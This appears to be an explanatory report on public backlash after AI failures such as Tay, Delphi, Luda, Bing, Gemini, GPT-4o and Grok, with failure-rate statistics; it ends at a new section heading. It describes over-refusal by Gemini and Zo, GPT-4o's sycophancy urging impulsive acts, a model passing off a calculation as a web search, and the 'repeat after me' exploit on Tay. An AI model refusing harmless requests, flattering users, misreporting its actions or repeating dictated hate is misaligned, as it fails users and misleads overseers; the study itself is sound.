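# Public backlash to rare moral failures of deployed AI systems, from Tay and Ask Delphi to Gemini image generation

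## Which episodes are at issue, and what do they have in common?

Since 2016, companies and research institutes have several times apologised for, restricted or switched off an AI system after some of its responses angered the public. In many of these episodes, the system seems to have worked acceptably for most users, and people were angry about a small number of racist, cruel or absurd responses.

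Delphi, a program that predicts people's moral judgements, is a clear example. The Allen Institute for AI released it on 14 October 2021 through a public website called Ask Delphi, where visitors could type in a situation and get a short verdict such as "it's bad" or "it's okay". In tests that accompanied the launch, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) endorsed up to 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts, but the site became famous for some of its mistakes. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) reported that Delphi rated a white-supremacist slogan "good", rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay, and approved of genocide if the user added "if it makes everyone happy".

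One hope is that the public will tolerate an AI system's occasional moral failures if it errs no more often than people do. Testing this requires a standard, and a workable one is *typical human moral judgement*, meaning the verdict that most people in a stated population give on a situation. The choice of population matters a good deal. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the US, and released the collection without endorsing every judgement in it as correct. A system can therefore match its standard and still be wrong. Even if it departs from the standard on only one query in a thousand, the public may remember it for that query alone.

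In this report, a *deployed system* is any AI system that the public can use, including research demos like Ask Delphi as well as commercial products. A *salient output* is a single, widely shared response that comes to represent the system. *Backlash* is public condemnation strong enough to make the developer issue a statement or change something, so it excludes complaints that the developer ignores.

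### How a chatbot comes to respond as it does

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. The text shapes what the model can produce. Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, built its chatbot Lee Luda on data from 10 billion conversations on the messenger KakaoTalk, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021), and the result sounded much like a young Korean texting a friend. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, training it further towards the behaviour they want. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores each answer with several reward signals (whether it is correct,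 whether it is safe, whether users like it), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as a list of rules, and changing the weight of one signal can alter answers on subjects its designers never considered.

Developers can quickly change two layers around the trained model, the system prompt and the output filters. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives from the developer before the user's message. When an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, misbehaved in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night, whereas going back to the older model took around 24 hours. A bad instruction takes effect just as fast. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed an outdated line in the system prompt for extremist posts by its chatbot Grok in July 2025, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's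 AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. Output filters block or replace certain responses before the user sees them. Delphi's researchers added several after the website went viral, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*. Filters work best against failures that somebody has already thought of, which is one reason developers so often add them after something has gone wrong.

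### How often, how bad, how visible, and whose doing

Public discussion of these episodes tends to conflate four things that can vary independently: how often a system fails, how bad the failure is, how many people see it, and who caused it.

The *failure rate* is the share of all responses that people judge unacceptable. The *conditional failure rate* is the same share for one kind of input, such as long conversations or questions about race. Because failures cluster, a low failure rate can hide a high conditional one. The chatbot for Microsoft's search engine Bing, which became known by its internal name, Sydney, shows why both rates matter. In February 2023, a week into a limited trial, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported 71% thumbs-up for the chatbot's answers. It also conceded that replies could stray from the intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, though it told users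 that most of them "won't run into it". A follow-up in the same series added that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of those very long conversations went wrong and no others did. The failure rate per conversation would be 1% × 50%, or 0.5%, and Microsoft's reassurance would be true. But a user who likes very long conversations would face a 50% chance of failure in each one. The real proportions are unknown because neither post gives a count of the bad replies. An *edge case* is an unusual or contested input on which a normally acceptable system may respond badly. The conditional failure rate on edge cases is often the number that matters in a public argument, because people go looking for those inputs.

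An error rate also treats all errors alike. An early version of Delphi said it is immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children, an example that Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recalls. An accuracy score counts that error the same as a verdict in favour of genocide, as one mismatch. The harm also depends on who is reading. Most people who shared the potato verdict were presumably laughing at it. But someone alone with a *companion chatbot*, which is designed for continuing personal or emotional conversation, may act on what it produces. If that person is a child or is thinking of suicide, one bad reply can do more harm than many silly ones.

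*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests, is hard to place on a scale of severity because the harm depends on what the user does next, which nobody can tell from the reply alone. A single flattering reply looks harmless in a screenshot, but OpenAI wrote that its April 2025 update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company linked such behaviour to mental health risks.

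How visible a system's responses are depends a lot on where they appear. Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and Grok answers users on the same network, now called X. Both posted in public, so everyone could see a bad reply as soon as it appeared. The Verge pointed out that Delphi attached a link to every answer for sharing it on Twitter. Luda chatted in private, and its remark that it "really hates" lesbians became public because one user captured the conversation.

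The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm from AI, offers a crude measure of how widely the press reported each episode. It lists 28 reports for Tay and 13 for Luda (*Korean Chatbot Luda Made Offensive Remarks towards Minority Groups*), and three for Delphi (*Research Prototype AI, Delphi, Reportedly Gave Racially Biased Answers on Ethics*). These counts depend on what people choose to submit, and they are a poor guide to how much people used a system. Luda had more than 750,000 users, while Delphi received 3 million unique queries within a few weeks.

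The episodes also differ in who brought the failure about. An *elicited failure* is one that a user deliberately tried to produce. Tay is the standard example. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* blamed the chatbot's offensive posts on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had found a vulnerability within its first 24 hours online. A *systematic failure* recurs across users because of a design choice, an update or an instruction. The image generator in Google's Gemini app produced one in February 2024, when it put people of varied ethnicity into historical scenes where they did not belong. Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. Users could therefore get such images from an ordinary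 request, without trying to cause a failure.

Gemini's trouble also illustrates *overcorrection*, in which a fix for one kind of failure produces another kind. Google had tuned the model to avoid known faults of earlier image generators. The model also showed *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Raghavan admitted that it had come to treat some "very anodyne prompts as sensitive".

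Many cases fall between elicited and systematic. A user who adds "if it makes everyone happy" to a question about genocide is trying to trip Delphi up. But Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) described a user who entered "a white man walking towards you at night", got "It's okay", and then got a racist answer after changing "white" to "black". This user was also probing Delphi, but the sentence contains no trick, and someone with no interest in embarrassing anyone might have typed it.

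Grok's record is mixed in the same way. In May 2025 it answered unrelated questions with long passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, without coaxing from users, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* reported. After the antisemitic posts of July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", partly blaming users. xAI's team traced the posts to an update that had brought back discarded instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Both accounts may well be right, since an instruction can make a system easy for users to provoke.

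Showing that users provoked a failure does not settle who is to blame. When Koreans argued over Luda, Lee Jae-woong, the former head of the ride-sharing company Socar, held Luda's developer responsible rather than the users who had exploited the chatbot. Microsoft called the Tay affair an attack but, in the same statement, took full responsibility for not having foreseen it. Most explanations of cause also come from the developers, who have an obvious interest in blaming an isolated fault or malicious users.

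### The episodes

| Date | System | Kind of output | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Tay, chatbot on Twitter | Racist and sexist posts | Microsoft took it offline and apologised |
| January 2021 | Lee Luda, chatbot on Facebook Messenger | Abuse of sexual minorities and disabled people | Scatter Lab apologised and suspended it (Yonhap) |
| October 2021 | Delphi, research demo | Racist, homophobic and pro-genocide verdicts | A disclaimer within days, then terms that users had to accept (Carnegie Council) |
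| February 2023 | Bing's chatbot ("Sydney") | Disturbing replies in long conversations | Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns a session and 50 a day |
| February 2024 | Gemini image generation | Historically false images of people; refusals | Google paused images of people (Raghavan) |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Flattery and agreement with harmful impulses | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
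| May and July 2025 | Grok on X | "White genocide" passages; antisemitic posts | After the July posts, xAI disabled the bot and apologised (Engadget) |
| Early 2026 | Grok's image tools | Sexualised images of real people | xAI restricted image generation and editing |
| 2024 to 2026 | Companion chatbots used by minors | Sexual conversation; harmful replies to users in distress | Families sued; developers added age limits and parental controls |

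The most consistent feature these episodes share is that the public found problems the developer's tests had missed. Microsoft had run user studies and stress tests on Tay. OpenAI's formal evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* attributed Bing's trouble to "a handful of cases" and said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate conversations. Delphi's researchers admitted they were surprised by how hard people online had worked to expose its limits, and Carnegie Council thought that surprise inexcusable five years after Tay.

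Developers also tended to act quickly and without publishing a count of bad responses. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. xAI's faulty July update ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, and Google paused its feature about three weeks after launching it. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI gave no count or rate of bad responses when they explained the failures of Tay, Gemini and GPT-4o.

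The episodes differ in how rare the failures were, which affects what we can learn from them. The GPT-4o update changed the default manner of a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a large share of those users were getting flattery, their complaints were about the system's ordinary behaviour and are weak evidence of how well people tolerate rare failures. Delphi provides much more direct evidence, since people endorsed most of its verdicts in testing. The companion chatbots are harder to classify because their conversations are private and the gravest harm may come from very few of them.

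## How rare were the failures?

In most of these episodes, nobody outside the company can say how rare the failures were, because the developer never published a count of bad responses. Meta and Google, however, each published a rate while people were still complaining. Users of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 flagged roughly one reply in a thousand as inappropriate. Google reported harmful or obscene content on fewer than one in 7 million unique search queries for which it showed an AI-written summary. These rates are hard to compare because the companies counted very different things. Even the lower rate could still mean that bad responses appeared regularly.

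### Small rates at a large scale

If a system fails with probability p on each use and people use it N times, the expected number of failures is Np. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a million uses a day would therefore produce an average of ten failures a day, even though 99.999% of its responses are acceptable. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which in this example is more than 99.99% on any given day.

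If one response in a million is a failure, a system that answers a million queries a day will fail once a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one failure on any given day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people send language models billions of queries a day in total. At the same rate, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures.

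Real failures are not independent, since a bad update or a faulty instruction causes many at once. The expected number of failures is still Np, but clustering means more days with no failures and some days with very many.

### What testing can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of seeing none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests. With a million uses a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures daily.

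Under the rule of three, lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in a billion takes 3 billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs that are too rare for plain sampling to be practical, with probabilities between those two rates.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Microsoft could have run 3,000 short conversations with Bing's chatbot without learning how it behaved after 15 questions.

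Another difficulty is that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave five small, freely available models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When the models always picked the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the rate rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. These requests all asked for something harmful, so the results are poor evidence of how the models treat ordinary users. But someone looking for an embarrassing output can repeat a request as often as they like and publish only the worst answer.

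### What deliberate probing does to the numbers

If 1% of uses are attacks, 5% of attacks succeed, and ordinary use fails once in 100,000 times, then a million uses would produce 500 failures from 10,000 attacks and about 10 from 990,000 ordinary uses. Attacks would cause about 98% of the failures despite being only 1% of uses.

A developer in that position could fairly argue that an ordinary user was very unlikely to encounter a failure, and that the screenshots gave a misleading picture of what most people saw. But the developer would still be responsible for the failures. Anyone releasing a chatbot to the public should expect attacks, and the 5% success rate depends on the system, so the developer might have been able to lower it. When a system posts in public, as Tay did, it often insults people who did not provoke it. The developer would also be responsible for the ten failures that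 nobody tried to cause.

The 98% figure depends heavily on the assumed failure rate for ordinary use. If ordinary use failed once in 1,000 times, it would produce 990 failures, and the attackers' share would fall to about a third. So a developer that blames attackers needs to show how often the system fails without them. Microsoft gave no such figure when it blamed a coordinated attack for Tay's posts.

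### BlenderBot 3

Meta eventually released data that makes this comparison possible for one of its chatbots, BlenderBot 3. It opened the bot to adults in the US as a research demo in August 2022 and required users to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Within days, Fortune reported that the bot was repeating Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president (Hearing 2022, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*).

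Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reported that 0.16% of responses had been flagged as rude or inappropriate. Meta added a note after the criticism, in which Joelle Pineau, then its head of fundamental AI research, called some of the responses painful to see. She gave a newer figure of 0.11% of 260,000 messages, or fewer than 300. However, only 25% of participants had given any feedback.

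Xu, Ju and colleagues at Meta later checked how reliable those flags were. Their 2023 paper, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 2.76 million of the bot's messages from August to November 2022. Users had flagged 0.1% of them as inappropriate, but crowdworkers who judged a sample put the share at 1.1%. Three crowdworkers rated each message, and the majority decided. If the same rate applied in the first few days, the 260,000 messages included nearly 2,900 inappropriate ones. Of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, the crowdworkers rated 45.8% as good.

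Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier (a program that detects offensive text) flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the bot's messages, and crowdworkers judged 2.4% of those messages inappropriate, compared with 0.59% in standard conversations. About 62% of the inappropriate messages therefore came from adversarial conversations, and the rest came from standard ones. This split is rough. It may also be partly circular, because an offensive reply from the bot could itself help push a conversation over the 5% threshold.

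The crowdworkers also judged the human side of the conversations and found 10.3% of people's messages inappropriate, or 4.8% in standard conversations. By this measure, the bot was about one-ninth as likely to be offensive as the people talking to it, yet it still got bad headlines. People are probably ruder to a demo chatbot than to another person, so this was an easy standard to meet. Still, the result suggests that the public may not forgive a machine just because it errs no more often than people do.

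### AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries placed above search results, to users throughout the US. People soon shared summaries that suggested eating rocks or using glue to stick cheese to pizza. Google replied in a post, *AI Overviews: About last week*, that it had found less than one policy violation per 7 million unique queries.

A policy violation here means content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules. An answer can be absurdly wrong without breaking them, and Google did not say whether the glue advice counted as a violation, describing it only as "less-than-helpful". Google also claimed that AI Overviews were about as accurate as an older search feature, but gave no error rate for either.

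Google's rate also counts unique queries, which presumably means that a search made by a million people counts once, so a harmful summary on a popular search would barely change the rate. Google mentioned monitoring feedback and outside reports but did not describe checking a random sample. If it mainly counted reported violations, BlenderBot's record suggests that the true rate could be several times higher.

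Google's figure may still be roughly right, and a rate that low would be impressive. By July 2025 AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*. If each user saw one summary a month, on a query that nobody else had typed, a rate of one in 7 million would mean nearly 300 violations a month.

The public's impression of how common the failures were was also unreliable. Google said that a very large number of the screenshots were faked, including some with dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and that those summaries had never appeared. It also said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshot went viral. That query is an edge case because the web has almost nothing on it except satire.

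### Why a company's own figures are weak evidence

A company under criticism has an interest in reporting a low failure rate. It chooses what counts as a failure, what to divide by and which weeks to include, and outsiders can rarely check the result because the conversations are private. User feedback is also an imperfect measure because people sometimes like the bad responses.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They used Claude models to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe belief distortion, such as confirming a delusion, was possible in 0.076% of conversations. That is about 1 in 1,300, or 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle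 had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average, so a developer counting complaints would have missed them. These figures are also self-reported. One Claude model graded the conversations of others, and the figures measure the potential for harm more than harm itself. But Sharma and colleagues published their definitions and checked the grading against human labels, so readers can at least see what they counted.

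There is much less data on the better-known episodes. Luda and Delphi have usage figures but no count of bad responses, and for Tay, Gemini's images and the GPT-4o update, even the total number of responses is missing. Bing's thumbs-up rate shows how many answers people liked, but not how many were disturbing.

### Forecasting failures before release

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate rare failures without running millions of tests. A query that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a bad one, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test set.

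Jones and colleagues estimate how much worse the worst query will be in a larger set than in the test. They convert each query's p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For the highest scores, log S(ψ) is approximately a straight line, aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score of the worst query among n, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ.

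Suppose, for illustration, that the top 1% of test queries begins at a score of −2.5 and the top 0.1% at −2.0. Queries with those scores have about a 1 in 200,000 and a 1 in 1,600 chance of producing a bad answer, so a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly find no bad answers. If every tenfold increase in queries adds another 0.5, the worst query among 100,000 will score about −1.0, which corresponds to a 7% chance of a bad answer.

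Jones and colleagues studied requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That margin is wide, but the forecasts are still useful to a developer who would otherwise have seen no failures. A model wrote the queries, and the researchers never tested a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the test set. They also assumed that the public would send the same kinds of query as the testers. That assumption would have failed for several of the systems in this report, whose users looked for inputs the developers had not considered.

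Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a single query with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocuous rewordings of a query could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a safe result for one phrasing is weak evidence that another is safe.

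OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another approach, which is to replay real conversations. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then look for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, and the results are used to forecast how often each will occur after release. Once the model is released, the company compares the forecasts with what it did. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

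*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. But they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The worst error was in forecasting how often the model would pass off a calculation as a web search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

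Outsiders can run a version of this test. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data. An independent estimate that accurate would have made most of the episodes since 2016 much easier to judge.

Testing can still miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 1 in 200,000, a service that handles a million messages a day would still produce about five failures a day. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of catching it, but a service with 10 million conversations a day will produce it about once a day.

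## Why was Tay withdrawn within a day?

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. Users deliberately provoked many of the worst posts, so Tay is a good test of whether people excuse an AI system for failures that others deliberately cause.

### What happened on the day

Microsoft already ran XiaoIce, a popular chatbot in China. Microsoft later said its researchers had wondered whether a similar program would captivate people in a very different culture, so they built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, and its training material included improvisational comedians' repartee (Neff and Nagy, *Talking to Bots*, 2016). It wrote in slang and emojis, told jokes and commented on users' selfies. People could talk to it on Twitter and messaging apps,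 and according to its Twitter profile, these conversations would make it smarter (AFP, *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot*, 2016).

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together Tay's first day from posts on Twitter and on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A thread about Tay opened on 4chan's politics section at 11:00, and for nearly six hours its users baited Microsoft's chatbot more or less at random, without much success. At about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally discovered that the phrase "repeat after me" made Tay post whatever text came next. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on 4chan that let anyone do the same.

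Tay's posts that day included praise for Hitler, a denial of the Holocaust and a call for genocide. One post insulted Zoë Quinn, a games developer who had been a frequent target of online harassment. Quinn complained in reply that it had taken people only hours to ruin the bot, and blamed "content-neutral algorithms" (Fortune, 2016). Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst posts, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Tay signed off just after midnight, saying it needed sleep.

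Deleting the tweets did little to contain the story because people had already taken screenshots. Gizmodo warned that some might be fake, though Microsoft had by then acknowledged the trolling. Visibrain's *How Twitter reacted to Microsoft’s racist chatbot disaster* (2016) counted 133,160 tweets about the incident between Wednesday morning and Friday afternoon, more than Tay had posted.

A week later, Tay briefly came back online. Microsoft said it had released the bot by accident during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck repeating one message several times a second until Microsoft shut it down again.

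### Did Tay learn to be racist?

The evidence that Twitter taught Tay to be racist is weaker than the headlines suggested. Exploring Possibility Space first claimed that dictated phrases had entered Tay's vocabulary and resurfaced in later conversations, but its author withdrew the claim the same day after searching for examples and finding none. As far as he could tell, Tay had repeated each phrase once, on request, and trolls had then spread the result.

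Business Insider reported that only some of Tay's offensive posts came from users asking it to repeat them. Tay appears to have composed others itself, such as its claim that the comedian Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". When a reporter for MIT Technology Review doubted that Tay could summarise a Wikipedia entry, it sent a reply about rape. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains such output as word association. Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and link it to other material it had processed, but it had very little grasp of context.

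It is unclear whether those associations came from Tay's original training data or from its conversations that day. Microsoft has never confirmed that "repeat after me" was the vulnerability, or said whether someone programmed the feature or Tay learned it.

Nobody appears to have counted the offensive share of Tay's posts. Press reports put its output at about 96,000 tweets when Microsoft took it offline, while Neff and Nagy give roughly 93,000 at the end of April. If deletions explain the whole difference, Microsoft removed about 3,000 tweets, or 3%. This is a very rough guess, because both totals are rounded, Tay posted more during its accidental return, and Microsoft may have deleted harmless tweets or missed offensive ones. The estimate is consistent with most of Tay's posts having been harmless, but it can't establish that.

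### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's account of the failure changed over two days. In its first statement, which The Verge (2016) added to its report on the Thursday, Microsoft called Tay a learning project and said its inappropriate responses were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". In another statement that day, included in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized on the Friday.

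Lee blamed attackers and accepted responsibility. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He argued that developers cannot fully predict how people will misuse a system without learning from mistakes, so they have to improve it with many people, "often in public forums".

How persuasive this is depends a lot on the vulnerability, which Lee did not name. If it was the "repeat after me" feature, the abuse was not hard to foresee, because a chatbot that publishes whatever strangers dictate will publish hate speech if one of them dictates it. Exploring Possibility Space suspected that an engineer had written the feature for testing and nobody had removed it, which would make this an ordinary quality-control failure. But the author had no access to Tay's code and admitted that he was extrapolating.

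Tay also had filters for some sensitive subjects. It gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014, and near-identical ones about Gamergate, a harassment campaign in which Quinn had been a target. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar thought Microsoft should have done the same for words like "Holocaust" and "genocide". Fortune pointed out that a bot launched by Coca-Cola had run into similar trouble a year earlier.

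### Was the abuse predictable?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the fullest argument, in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, that Microsoft should have expected Tay to do something unexpected, even if it could not have anticipated this particular attack. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Developers of ordinary software can usually trace an error to the code that caused it, because the code stays fixed after release. With learning software they often can't, and they can't be confident about how it will behave next month. Miller and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is a reason to keep a program away from the public and doesn't excuse its developers afterwards.

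If users dictated most of the worst posts, Tay's learning had little to do with those posts, and this argument applies only to the rest. But that would strengthen the charge that Microsoft should have foreseen the abuse, because a feature that repeats text on command is very predictable.

Miller and colleagues would have tested Tay on volunteers, controlled what they could say to it, and had something like a university ethics board review the plan. Lee would presumably answer that Microsoft had already run user studies, which missed the problem. Volunteers in a controlled study are unlikely to behave like 4chan users, but Microsoft could have paid people to do so. Lee's argument for learning in public also does not explain why Tay had to post its replies to all of Twitter without anyone checking them first.

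Miller and colleagues argued that professional standards required at least human monitoring for the first 24 hours, and claimed that this would have kept every offensive post from public view. The claim is strong but not absurd. Tay posted about 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 100 a minute. At ten seconds per tweet, about 17 reviewers working at once could have read everything before it went out, though busy times would have required more. Tired reviewers would have let some offensive posts through, and the delay would have made Tay duller to talk to, but Microsoft could easily have afforded the reviewers for a day.

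Some critics gave Microsoft credit for its response. The AI ethics researcher Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, thought the company should have known better, since the state of the art was already more advanced than Tay. But she had not felt a need to write about the incident because Microsoft "took ownership of their mistake". Miller and colleagues were less generous, noting that nobody outside Microsoft knew whether it had acted because of Tay's posts or because of the outcry about them.

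### Whom did people blame?

Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April, and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a naive victim and blamed Twitter or humanity in general for corrupting it. One compared it to a child raised by a bad village. Others saw it as a threat, often with references to *The Terminator*, and worried about technology escaping human control.

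The two researchers reject both views as too simple. They argue that Tay's posts came from a combination of its design, its users and people's ideas about what a chatbot is for, and they call this *symbiotic agency*. They do not report how many tweets expressed each view, so we can't tell from the study which was more common. Symbiotic agency seems right as an account of how the posts came about, but it leaves open who should have prevented them.

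In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) examined 56 news stories in Spanish and English from April to November 2016, a period that excludes the first week of reporting. Twitter users were held responsible in 40% of the stories and Microsoft in only 17%. A third of the stories presented Tay as the victim, sometimes calling it a "baby robot", while 12% mentioned harm to women or to ethnic and religious minorities. The researchers thought this coverage served Microsoft's interests. In their view, users were responsible for what they wrote to Tay, but only Microsoft was responsible for what Tay posted.

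People in this sample largely accepted Microsoft's account of who had caused the failure, but the company still did not bring Tay back. Knowing that trolls were behind a post does not make it less offensive to the people it insults. It also gives the company no reason to leave the system running while anyone can provoke similar posts.

### Why did XiaoIce do better?

Lee said that XiaoIce was being used by some 40 million people in China, "delighting with its stories and conversations". Neff and Nagy give a lower figure of 20 million registered users and report more than 10 billion conversations. By comparing Tay with XiaoIce, Lee implied that the technology was sound and that Tay's users were to blame for its failure.

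The platforms probably explain part of the difference between Tay and XiaoIce. Neff and Nagy describe Twitter as a place with known cultures of harassment and pranking, and XiaoIce's platforms, mainly Weibo and WeChat, as less public. Trolls have much less reason to provoke an offensive reply that nobody else can see. But Weibo is a microblogging service like Twitter, and Neff and Nagy doubt that the platforms alone explain the difference. Chinese users also post under state censorship, which may have discouraged political provocation.

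The bots' controls are harder to compare. Lee did not describe XiaoIce's filters, and Microsoft had had about two years to fix XiaoIce's faults since its launch in 2014, compared with 16 hours for Tay. Because the bots differed in platform, users, controls and age, the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

It also can't show that XiaoIce rarely failed. If one conversation in a million had gone badly wrong, 10 billion conversations would have included 10,000 bad ones. Most would have stayed private, so XiaoIce could have avoided a scandal despite giving thousands of offensive replies.

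### Zo

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016, starting on the messaging app Kik. Zo was much more cautious about sensitive subjects, roughly as Azhar had recommended. But in 2018 Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz that it refused to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, however harmless, though it would discuss Christianity. She called it "politically correct to the worst possible extreme". Microsoft had overcorrected, and Zo was an early example of the over-refusal that later models also showed. It was arguably discriminatory too, since it prevented Muslim and Jewish teenagers, but not Christian ones, from mentioning their religion.

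The caution did not reliably prevent offence either. In July 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran violent in a conversation about healthcare. Later that month, Business Insider got it to describe Windows as spyware. Microsoft still kept Zo running until 2019, when it withdrew the chatbot from one platform after another.

Zo stayed online after making an offensive remark about a religion, which suggests that even a remark like that need not get a chatbot withdrawn. A reporter had obtained the remark in conversation, and there were not many similar posts for people to share. Tay had posted its worst remarks publicly on Twitter, where hundreds of users were competing to elicit more.

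### Lee Luda

South Korea's Lee Luda complicates this explanation because it also talked to people in private, which made its failures harder to see. Even so, one captured conversation was enough to start an argument about all of them. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot in January 2021.

The controversy over Luda was also about how Scatter Lab had collected the KakaoTalk conversations used to build it, a problem that better replies could not have fixed. So it is hard to say how much of the backlash was about the hateful replies alone. Tay is the clearer case because Microsoft said it had used public data, and few people objected to that. Tay's public hate speech was enough to end the product within a day, even though users had dictated much of it and the press mostly blamed those users.

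## Why was Delphi condemned when it usually agreed with people?

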